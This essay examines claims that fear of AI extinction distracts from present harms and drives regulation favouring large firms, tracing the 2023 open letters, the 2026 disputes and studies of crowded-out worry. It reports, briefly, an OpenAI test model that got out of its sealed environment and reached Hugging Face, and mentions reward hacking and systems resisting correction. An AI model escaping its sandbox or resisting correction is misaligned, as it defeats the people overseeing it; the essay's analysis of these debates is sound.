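# How Public Concern about AI Risk Affects Attention to Other Issues and the Shape of Regulation

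## The two claims and where they came from

Public concern about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) ranges from worry about lost jobs and faked videos to the fear that advanced systems could escape human control and end human life. The fear of losing control entered mainstream politics in 2023, and critics have since claimed that it causes two harmful side effects.

The first claim, called the distraction argument, is that alarm about a future catastrophe takes up news coverage, officials' time and donors' money that would otherwise go to the harms AI systems already cause, so those harms continue unaddressed. A common example is recommender systems, the software that picks and ranks the posts and videos each user sees. If a parliament spends its only AI hearings of the year on runaway machines, it has none left for the effects of ranking software on users.

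The second claim is that the same alarm leads to regulation that concentrates control of the most capable AI. Frightened voters and lawmakers want strict rules, such as requiring developers to hold a licence before training a large model. Compliance costs so much, or the rules forbid so much, that only a few rich companies and governments can keep working with the most capable systems. Everyone else uses AI on their terms or does without. Critics often add that the big companies want this outcome, and they call it regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the regulated industry, or part of it, rather than the public.

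The two claims are often paired, but they are in some tension: under one, lawmakers neglect AI, and under the other, they regulate it too heavily. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, found critics making both complaints about the same companies. These critics argue that talk of extinction encourages red tape that locks in large firms, and that it also lets those firms look eager for regulation while their existing products escape it. Both claims can be true if the new rules cover the training of future models but not today's products, and either can be true without the other.

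### Terms

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For example, an AI system could help a small group design a pathogen deadlier and more contagious than natural ones, which then spreads worldwide. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that the literature gives more attention to another route, in which a system more capable than people pursues a badly specified goal and resists its makers' attempts to correct it. They would reserve the term mainly for extinction, because most of the public argument is about extinction, although philosophers also count a permanent collapse of civilisation or an inescapable dystopia. They find both advocates and critics using "existential", "catastrophic" and "extreme" interchangeably. Some writers on AI ethics also use "existential"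 for a threat to the survival of a particular person or community.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. For example, a single system might be able to do both an accountant's job and a chemist's. Definitions vary, and how close AGI is depends on which one is used. Scenarios in which machines escape human control usually assume AGI or something more capable, but the pathogen scenario does not, because a narrower system might be enough for someone who wanted to cause harm.

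Present harms are harms AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud, manipulation, privacy loss and job loss. Software that marks down job applicants because of their race is an example. People often call these "near-term" harms, as opposed to "long-term" ones. Bristow and colleagues object to both labels because discrimination will not go away soon and systems that slip out of control could do serious damage within a decade.

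A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it no longer is. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the "weights", the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and modify, such as Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights on servers it controlled, so it could cut off a user or change the model. Meta cannot take back a copy of Llama 2 that someone has already downloaded. This matters for the second claim because a rule that a company can satisfy by monitoring its own servers may be impossible to satisfy for a model that other people run on their own computers.

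### Two research communities

Before 2023, most researchers who studied the dangers of AI belonged to one of two communities that had little contact with each other. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of both to the mid-2010s, when organisations were starting to put AI systems to practical use.

AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. Its researchers study systems in use and the people they affect. They ask, for example, whom a facial recognition system misidentifies, or whether someone refused a loan by software can appeal. The field's two main conferences, AIES (AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency), both began in 2018.

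AI safety has different origins. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what would happen if people built a machine more intelligent than themselves. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Dario Amodei and colleagues, turned that worry into five engineering problems. These include reward hacking, where a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted, and the problem of supervising a system whose work people cannot fully check. The field also drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Many of its members came to regard existential risk as a moral priority. AI safety has no dedicated peer-reviewed conference, and much of its newest work appears in preprints and blog posts.

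Safety and ethics researchers tend to explain the same failure differently. According to Roytburg and Miller, a safety researcher looks for a wrongly specified objective, while an ethics researcher looks at the institutions around the system and the old inequities it reproduces. Bristow and colleagues think the deeper disagreement is about probability. In their account, safety researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build autonomous systems they cannot control, while ethics researchers put the chance of that in the foreseeable future near zero. The two groups also differ in their values, with safety researchers counting future generations among the people they are trying to protect and ethics researchers giving priority to those who carry the heaviest burdens now.

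Two groups have tried to measure the distance between AI ethics and AI safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Three quarters of the ethics papers never mentioned AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned AI ethics. Only 32 papers set out to discredit the other side, and ethics papers did so about four times as often as safety papers (1.48% against 0.34%). A paper on making image classifiers robust to noise counts as disengaged even though it has no particular reason to discuss racial justice, so disengagement can come from specialisation as easily as from disdain.

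Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and that about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. The divide looks less sharp among authors with at least two papers, 51% of whom counted as "mixed". But the study sorted papers by keyword, and a single term from the other field's list was enough to make a paper mixed, so the category includes people with very slight ties to the other field. Both datasets run into 2025, so they describe the communities during the public quarrel as well as before it.

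Dividing the debate into two camps is also a simplification. Bristow and colleagues describe the camps as stereotypes that people use in the debate, and say that open-source developers, security professionals, investors, and people who want AI to advance as fast as possible fit neither. The camps share a good deal, including distrust of technology companies' promises and support for many of the same policies.

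### The spring of 2023

Tension between the communities was several years old by then, but few outsiders had noticed it. That changed within about ten weeks.

The first event was an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March and published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs were to write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The concerns in the letter ranged from propaganda and the automation of jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people. Its policy requests were also varied, and included tracking large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks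 to distinguish synthetic media from real media. More than 1,000 people had signed by the time the news spread, and the total later passed 30,000.

The letter's footnotes cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually called "Stochastic Parrots". Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They endorsed some of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" drowned these out and drew attention away from harms already under way, such as the exploitation of workers. This was an early and influential form of the distraction argument.

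Then on 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks laid much of the groundwork for current AI, announced that he had left Google. He wanted to discuss the dangers without having to consider the effect on the company, which he said had acted responsibly. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) lists his fears, which spanned the concerns of different research communities. He worried that convincing fakes might leave people unable to tell what was true and that workers might lose their jobs. He also no longer believed that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away.

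The third event involved the shortest text and caused the most trouble. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed it. The signatories included Hinton, his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic), but nobody from Meta's leadership.

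The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which they explained that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement might get them talking. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers also called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing. That point was not in the sentence people had signed, which was the part that spread.

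Heads of companies that sold AI had signed the warning about it, so critics could now claim that the industry was drawing attention away from other issues, or that it was inviting rules its smaller rivals could not afford to follow. They made these claims mostly in opinion pieces, interviews and social media posts. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, found hardly any scholarly work that laid out the case against existential-risk talk step by step.

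The dispute returned in September 2026, when Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement of AI models. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026), while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg pushed back (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, wrote that the call would turn out to be "just another bid for regulatory capture" unless the companies slowed down voluntarily. Two days after the essay, Lennard's *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026) revived the other claim, that such warnings distract from existing harms, and tied it to the statement of 2023.

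### Three questions

Much of this debate conflates three questions that need separate answers: whether the fear of AI is justified, whether it displaces other concerns, and whether the rules it prompts are good.

Suppose a town employs one engineer, and a resident warns that the dam upstream is cracking. If the resident is right, the engineer may spend the whole summer at the dam and skip the bridge inspections, so a true warning has taken attention away from the bridges. If the resident is wrong, the council may still be worried enough to hire a second engineer, who finds the dam sound within a week and starts on the bridges. The bridges then get more attention than they would have without the false alarm.

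The distraction argument has the same structure. Swoboda and colleagues wrote it out as premises and a conclusion, and every premise concerns how talk of existential risk affects investment, public debate and legislation. None concerns the probability of extinction, so people can accept or reject the argument whether or not they think the danger is real. The argument does require causation. Crowding out is a fall in attention or resources for one issue caused by a rise for another, so it would not include a fall in attention to present harms that happened during a wave of alarm but for an unrelated reason.

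Similarly, people's fears about AI do not determine which rules they support. Gebru and colleagues considered the pause letter's "powerful digital minds" imaginary but still supported watermarking. Someone very worried about extinction may oppose a licensing law because they think it would leave a dangerous technology in the hands of too few people.

The questions overlap when we judge whether an effect was bad, which helps explain why people merge them. Calling something a "distraction" is partly a judgment. Sending the engineer to a dam that really is failing displaces the bridge inspections, but hardly anyone would call the dam a distraction. A researcher can measure whether attention moved without holding any view on extinction, but whether the move was a mistake depends on how likely and how bad each danger is. The same goes for access. One can count the companies still able to train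 a frontier model after a licensing law takes effect without knowing who is right about AGI, but whether losing the others was justified depends on what the law prevented.

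## The argument that fear of AGI distracts from present harms

Critics who call talk of extinction a distraction make two different arguments, and many make both in the same article. In the accidental version, sincere people raise an alarm, and other problems get less attention because journalists, officials and researchers have limited time. In the strategic version, AI companies encourage the alarm because it advertises how powerful their products are and draws attention away from complaints about those products. Evidence about what executives privately believe bears only on the strategic version.

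### Scarce attention

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* gives the fullest version of the argument that the distraction is accidental. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues wrote the essay in 2023 in reply to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. One of the four is a vice president at Google. They argue that institutions have limited capacity. A government passes only so many laws a year, researchers can study only some of the possible risks, and funders have to choose. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so attention concentrates on a few subjects. Extinction is so severe that it can attract a lot of this attention even if it is very unlikely.

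Richards and colleagues compare the pull of AGI fears on public attention to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal damnation outweighs any earthly sacrifice. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so no ordinary problem can outweigh it. They object that societies do not set priorities this way. A large asteroid could also wipe out humanity, but governments spend little on deflecting one because an impact is improbable. They concentrate instead on problems such as the switch to clean energy.

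Scarce attention also affects the content of the rules. Limits on the open release of models make sense to someone who wants to stop an autonomous system from escaping control, but they could hinder efforts to make AI more transparent or prevent monopolies. Questions on a form about how research might contribute to extinction could replace questions about whether its results are reproducible or its models amplify social biases. In both cases, officials would have acted on AI, but the people harmed by today's systems might be no better off.

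Richards and colleagues support some research on existential risk and object only to making it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which is a narrower position than saying that extinction talk is a distraction. They think most of the people raising the alarm are sincere but have not considered the side effects. They also concede that talk of rogue AI has one use, which is to draw the attention of policymakers and the public to AI safety. That attention could also help with present harms.

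Richards and colleagues claim that prioritising existential risk may impair work on known harms, but that prioritising known harms does not impair work on existential risk. They reason that defences against today's scams and manipulation would also help against a more capable system, while speculation about a superintelligence's tactics gives regulators nothing they can use now. But this asymmetry is at most a tendency, because they also list existential-risk research that would probably be useful soon, including work on giving AI systems a sense of ethics and on detecting manipulative behaviour that nobody designed.

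Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, makes a moral argument that does not depend on scarcity. In remarks reproduced in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she says that AI systems already threaten or damage the lives of low-wage workers, disabled people and many others. She argues that waiting for a threat that also covers the most privileged person in the world implies that the threats to everyone else do not matter until then. Google pushed her out in 2019, partly because she had organised employees against a Pentagon contract, according to Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. When Hinton left Google, she told Fast Company she was disappointed that he had not supported Timnit Gebru and others years earlier, when they were taking real risks.

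Whittaker's complaint is about whose suffering counts as an emergency, so even doubling newspaper coverage of every AI harm would not answer it. The complaint applies fully to anyone who wants to postpone work on present harms, but much less to people who want work on both present and future harms to go ahead now, as the organisers of the extinction statement said they did.

### Alarm as a sales pitch

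In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the central passage, which compares the alarm to a magician's sleight of hand. The editors argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology companies because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". According to a summary by Swoboda and colleagues, they also argued that the image fuels a race between nations to develop AI and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion while other people go unheard.

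In *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender describe how fear of AGI might distract regulators from present harms. Hanna is a sociologist of AI labour at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, and Bender is a linguist and co-author of "Stochastic Parrots". The present harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. They contend that corporate labs publish papers that look scientific but can't be checked by outsiders, because the companies keep their training data secret. They argue that people who fear extinction then cite these papers, and regulators turn to imaginary scenarios. As an example of the result, they cite the voluntary commitments AI executives made to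 President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless.

Hanna and Bender also said that language models cannot reason, a claim that is much harder to maintain about the models of 2026. The harms they list do not depend on that claim, since a face-matching error can put an innocent person in jail whether or not the software can reason. Bender was still making the strategic argument in May 2026. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she told the BBC that AI companies were in effect saying "look over here" so that people would ignore environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

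AI executives have used the distraction argument themselves, which is a difficulty for the strategic version. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, did so in Fortune's *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction* (2023). Swoboda and colleagues cite Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, who said that current problems with AI deserved full attention. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful". Krishnan belongs to a camp that worries about too much regulation of AI, so his purpose in using the argument is nearly the opposite of Hanna's.

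If talk of extinction were good for the whole industry, these people would have no reason to discourage it. The strategic version of the argument is therefore more plausible when applied to particular companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders signed the 2023 statement, than to "Big Tech" as a whole.

### The critics of 2026

The September 2026 warnings began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic shortly before Amodei's call for a slowdown. He wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who also worked at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, and Hinton told the BBC that this was "not unreasonable".

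Lennard restated the strategic version without relying on motives. Whatever executives believe, she argued, talk of existential risk is a very convenient way for them to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines just as the warnings arrived. But if that opposition was strong enough to make executives want a distraction, then years of extinction talk had not prevented it from growing, which counts against her conclusion.

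Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argued that warnings of doom help sell AI, because a machine able to destroy humanity sounds like one that deserves a massive share of society's resources. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argued that constant attention to end-of-the-world scenarios was making AI's existing harms worse. He nonetheless defended Coxon against people trying to smear him, and valued the posts as a sign of what staff at the leading companies were thinking.

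The science writer Philip Ball comes closer to arguing that the distraction is accidental. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) accepts that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith and repeats a point by Jack Stilgoe, a science policy researcher, that claims about existential threats can create a smokescreen "whether intentionally or not". He adds his own argument that stories about rogue AI can deflect blame from companies. During a test, an OpenAI model that should have been in a sealed environment found a way to reach Hugging Face, a platform that hosts data and models. News reports said the model had "gone rogue", which could easily have led readers to overlook OpenAI's poor security. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that the company's engineers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and had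 accidentally left a route to the internet.

This kind of distraction can happen within a single article, so counting articles would not detect it. The incident is also hard to classify. It was a present harm, because the security breach had already happened, but it was also a small example of what people who fear loss of control worry about: a system getting past the limits its makers had set. An analyst who put all coverage of it under "existential risk" would find more distraction than one who divided the coverage between the two categories.

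In October, Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* went further and accused the industry of setting the terms of the debate. Ball thinks technology executives have cultivated a myth of brilliant men creating machines that nobody else can understand, and that they now seem to believe it. If he is right, it is hard to separate accident from strategy, because a company can profit from a fear that its leaders sincerely share.

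Gebru's version of the argument in 2026 was about control. In *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, a *Democracy Now!* interview (Goodman, 2026), she said that executives marketed faulty systems as superintelligent and lobbied to police themselves to avoid liability under existing law. She called this regulatory capture. A month later, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), she said the warnings about AI were a coded way of saying that it will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She connected the latest warnings to the defence contracts that OpenAI and Anthropic want and to their planned stock market listings.

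In the same conversation, Gebru recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he feared AI more than climate change. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human being and AI could. He had no chatbot to sell then, so his fear came before the commercial interest that supposedly explains it. This counts against the idea that the companies invented the alarm as marketing, but leaves open whether they found a use for it later.

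### Four alleged effects

In the reconstruction by Swoboda and colleagues, the first premise lists four effects of talk about existential risk:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while advocating self-regulation.
- AI companies frame public debate around future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on possible future systems.

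The argument assumes that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

They agree that investment rose. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. But they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the growth, and think ChatGPT more likely set off both. They add that richer companies could also spend more on present harms. Their explanation is plausible for 2023, although nobody has ruled out that fear contributed a little. Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell during the alarm of September 2026, which at least suggests that alarm about AI doesn't reliably attract investors.

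Swoboda and colleagues respond to the point about executives' dominance by noting that academics, politicians and philanthropists also signed the extinction statement. Executives in other industries have long had access to governments, and those in tobacco and energy generally played dangers down. Swoboda and colleagues infer that AI executives owe their prominence to money and power. Events in 2026 look more like what the critics described, with executives gaining access to policymakers while regulating themselves. In late September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, and within a week leading executives joined President Trump at the White House to sign voluntary safety standards, as Goodman reports. Yet Mark Zuckerberg, who had pushed back against the call for a slowdown, also signed, so executives did not have to warn about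 AI to be included.

Later events have most weakened the reply that there is limited evidence of companies steering debate towards future risks. Swoboda and colleagues supported this reply with two examples from 2024. Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model unacceptable and took the feature offline. OpenAI whistleblowers complained that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks. Neither example is strong evidence, because any company will respond to an embarrassing product failure, and a company can silence employees about specific dangers while its chief executive talks about danger in general. Amodei and the company heads who backed him in September 2026 wanted to slow down because of what future systems might do, and news coverage focused on those risks too. It is no longer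 reasonable to doubt that some of the largest AI companies frame public debate around future risks.

Swoboda and colleagues' second answer on framing has held up better. They argued that scaring the public would be a risky tactic for a company that wanted to avoid regulation, because frightened voters and officials are likely to demand more of it, including rules for current products. If they do, the framing does not distract from present harms.

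For the fourth effect, they looked at politicians. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in 2024 and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. These cases show that leaders can deal with present harms while people around them talk about extinction, but they don't rule out that the talk took up time that could have gone to present harms. California's legislators had already spent time passing the bill Newsom vetoed, and the veto doesn't show what they would otherwise have done with that time.

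Swoboda and colleagues also reject the linking premise, arguing that attention and resources are not always zero-sum. They cite 2023 data, collected by Erich Grunewald, that suggest interest in other AI harms held steady or grew as existential risk became more prominent. They acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might fund work to clean up training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. Overall, they judge the distraction argument largely unsupported.

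Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which gives him a stake in whether fear of AGI distracts from present harms. The paper discloses his affiliation, and readers can check its reasoning. The affiliation matters most for the choice of examples, because the paper tests each effect with a few cases rather than a systematic sample.

A bigger limitation is that the four effects mostly belong to the strategic version of the argument. Scarce attention, the whole basis of the essay by Richards and colleagues, appears mainly as an assumption to reject. Someone could accept every reply about companies and executives and still think that sincere scientists have taken up time regulators needed for other issues.

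### How much attention has to move

Fear of AGI distracts from present harms only if those harms receive less attention than they would have without that fear. This does not necessarily happen when existential risk takes up a larger share of the attention to AI, because total attention to AI can grow at the same time.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose newspapers publish 1,000 articles about AI in a month, of which 50 (5%) are about existential risk and 950 are about present harms. Then a wave of alarm raises the share for existential risk to 15%. If the total stays at 1,000, present harms get 850 articles, a loss of 100. If the total doubles, they get 1,700, a gain of 750. The break-even point is the total at which 85% of the articles equals the original 950:

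0.95 / 0.85 = 1.118

So attention to present harms falls only if total attention to AI grows by less than about 12%. If the shift were larger, with existential risk going from 5% to 50% of the articles, the total would have to rise by 90% to keep attention to present harms from falling.

The example assumes that every article not about existential risk is about present harms. Real coverage also includes product launches and company results. If articles about existential risk replace those, coverage of present harms need not shrink, even when total coverage does not grow.

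Comparing coverage before and after the alarm can also be misleading about cause. Suppose a popular new chatbot would have doubled coverage to 2,000 articles even without the alarm, with 1,900 of them about present harms. If the alarm changes the shares but adds no articles, present harms get 1,700, which is far more than the original 950 but 200 fewer than they would have had. For present harms to still get 1,900 articles, the alarm would have to increase total coverage by about 12%, to about 2,235. Rising coverage of present harms is therefore weak evidence against crowding out unless someone can estimate how much of the rise the alarm caused.

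Some kinds of attention can hardly grow. A news site can publish more articles, but a parliamentary committee with ten days of hearings a year may be unable to add an eleventh, and a grant programme with a fixed budget has the same problem. The accidental version is most plausible in such places, because a larger share for one issue leaves less for another. When total attention to AI does grow, the growth has to come from other subjects. Richards and colleagues worry about this too, and mention climate change, pandemics and migration crises as subjects that could lose attention.

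### What defenders answer

Defenders of existential-risk advocacy often ask why critics apply the argument selectively. Attention is scarce in medicine too, but hardly anyone complains that talk about hospital infections distracts from waiting lists. Reading about infections probably makes people more willing to read about other failings in hospitals. Some defenders suspect that the dispute is really about status. The people who warn about infections and waiting lists tend to be allies, whereas AI safety and AI ethics researchers are mostly different people. When a broadcaster treats one group as the authorities on AI, the other group and its causes lose standing.

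A contest over status may explain why the quarrel is so bitter, but an argument can be true even if people use it selectively. Such a contest can also crowd out other issues. If a producer invites a safety researcher on air instead of an ethics researcher, the audience hears about different harms. The defenders' suspicion also overlooks critics who simply think the extinction risk is imaginary. If interviewers kept asking these critics about extinction instead of present harms, they would call the subject a distraction, and they would be right about those interviews, whatever they thought of the people who study extinction risk.

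Other defenders say that worries about AI reinforce each other. *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023) replied to *Nature* within weeks that it was absurd to assume people cannot worry about two things at once. It argued that if algorithms designed to addict people to their devices are worsening a mental health crisis, society will find it harder to deal with every other threat. It added that attention to the newest models reveals dangers that are already close, such as AI helping people build weapons of mass destruction. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction.

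Some opponents of the AI industry already combine fear of AGI with concern about present harms. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* treats extinction and less extreme catastrophes as parts of one case against leaving AI to private companies. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have tested in survey experiments whether people's worries about AI compete. Even if these worries don't compete, a legislator who cares about both dangers may have room for only one bill. Combining the concerns also doesn't settle what to do when remedies conflict. Limits on open models, for example, might reduce one danger while making it harder for outsiders to study others.

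Price also objects, more fundamentally, that *Nature*'s editorial sets the wrong standard of proof. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Emergency departments already work this way, testing many healthy people with chest pain because sending one heart attack patient home is a far worse mistake than running an unnecessary test. For a threat to the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude guide. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in 10 million per flight, and he thinks the acceptable risk from AI should be no higher. To set the extinction risk aside, people would need to be extraordinarily confident, and he doubts that the editors had the expertise for that.

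Richards and colleagues would see Pascal's wager in Price's rule. Price anticipates this objection and accepts that a rule like his could forbid almost anything if people took tiny probabilities of enormous losses seriously. He answers that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. Ball complains that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% seems to have no basis. Price thinks that risk managers often have only rough and disputed expert estimates, and that they must still decide because doing nothing is also a choice.

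The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because Price argues for a low threshold for taking a risk seriously, while Richards and colleagues object to ranking extinction risk from AI high among the world's priorities. A society could pay several hundred specialists to study extinction and still spend most of its political time on fraud and discrimination. Price accepts that time and money are limited, and recommends that the same community work on both short-term and long-term risks to avoid wasteful specialisation. But even justified precautions take resources from other needs, as when an emergency department tests everyone with chest pain and other patients wait longer. Price does not say how much attention a serious but uncertain threat should get, or what a legislature should drop to make room for it.

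## Whether worry about one danger displaces worry about another

People may not have a fixed amount of worry in the way that a legislature has a fixed number of sitting days. If they do, someone frightened by an article about extinction has less concern left for fraud and discrimination, and the distraction argument holds even if editors and lawmakers play no part. Otherwise, the argument depends on what institutions do. Psychologists have studied the question for decades, mostly by asking whether other crises displace concern about climate change, and two political scientists have since tested it for AI.

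### Three hypotheses

The finite pool of worry is the hypothesis that more worry about one threat leaves less worry for others. Its best-known statement is by the psychologist Weber (2006), who wanted to explain why global warming frightened people so little. Weber warned that describing the consequences more vividly to make people worry more about warming might lower their concern about other risks, and advised scientists and officials to consider all the risks they wanted the public to keep in mind.

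Weber credited the idea to a 1991 paper by Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer. They found that people generally prefer to spread out emotionally powerful events, and proposed that this is because emotional resources run down and then recover. Their work did not show that fear of one hazard reduces fear of another. For direct evidence, Weber cited an experiment that James Hansen and colleagues ran with Argentine farmers. The farmers made the same decisions about crops in two scenarios, one of which included a forecast of bad La Niña weather. In each scenario they rated their worry about the climate, politics, the cost of supplies and crop prices from 0 to 10. The forecast raised their worry about the climate, but their worry about politics fell, although nothing political had changed. Within each scenario, farmers who worried more about politics also tended to worry less about the climate,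 with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47.

*Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and Van Lange, 2023) reports that the experiment had only 14 participants and calls it the first and only direct test of the hypothesis up to that point. With 14 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so neither of these correlations would be significant. Weber's other example was that Americans seemed to become less concerned about the environment and civil liberties as they became more concerned about terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but many other things changed in those months.

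The finite pool of attention is the more modest hypothesis that paying more attention to one threat leaves less for others, whether or not worry about them changes. A parent whose child is in hospital may not think about the mortgage for a week, but would still call it a serious worry if asked.

The affect generalisation hypothesis is the opposite of the finite pool of worry. It holds that a frightening event makes people anxious, which makes them worry more about other dangers too. Ekinci and Van Lange trace the hypothesis to a 1983 study by Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, who found that the perceived risk of one threat could carry over to others.

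Suppose a woman who already worries about deepfakes spends a week reading about extinction from AI. If worry is finite, she will tell a pollster that deepfakes worry her less than before. If only attention is finite, she will report the same level of worry but read and talk less about deepfakes. If affect generalises, she will report more worry about deepfakes, possibly even while reading less about them, because affect can generalise even when attention is limited.

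AI also differs from most of the cases psychologists have studied because its dangers share a source. Someone who learns that experts think AI could overpower humanity may reasonably conclude that it could also do their job. They would then worry more about present harms because of that inference, even without becoming more anxious in general. The difference hardly matters for the distraction argument, since both inference and general anxiety increase worry about present harms.

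### Climate concern during the pandemic

Researchers could test this on a much larger scale with COVID-19 than with the farmers. The pandemic began suddenly, for reasons unrelated to public opinion about older threats, and it frightened people all over the world.

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues tracked attention and worry during the pandemic in the United States, Italy and China. An early summary of the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), describes about 15,000 survey responses collected over time, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles from six cities between December 2019 and August 2020. The team added about 5,000 responses from a representative American survey in April 2020. As attention to and worry about COVID-19 increased, attention to climate change fell but worry about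 it did not. When a person's worry about COVID-19 rose, their worry about climate change tended to be higher too.

In 2020 Sisco and colleagues concluded that "worry begets worry". In the published abstract, they more cautiously report limited evidence for a finite pool of worry. Caution makes sense because the virus reached everyone at about the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. The team also found that people seeing the two threats as related explained part of the pattern, but not all of it.

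In the 2020 results, when attention to COVID-19 rose on Twitter and in the news, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but attention to the economy and unemployment rose. The pandemic was destroying jobs, so stories often covered both. Whether talk of extinction takes attention from job loss or deepfakes may therefore depend on whether people see these as parts of one story about AI or as separate subjects.

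Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed 2,777 UK residents in April 2019 and reached 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of COVID-19 lockdown. On three of four questions about how serious climate change was, the average answer did not change significantly. The exception was its seriousness for "you and your family", which fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Participants became more convinced that climate change was real and that people were causing it, but these shifts were also tiny.

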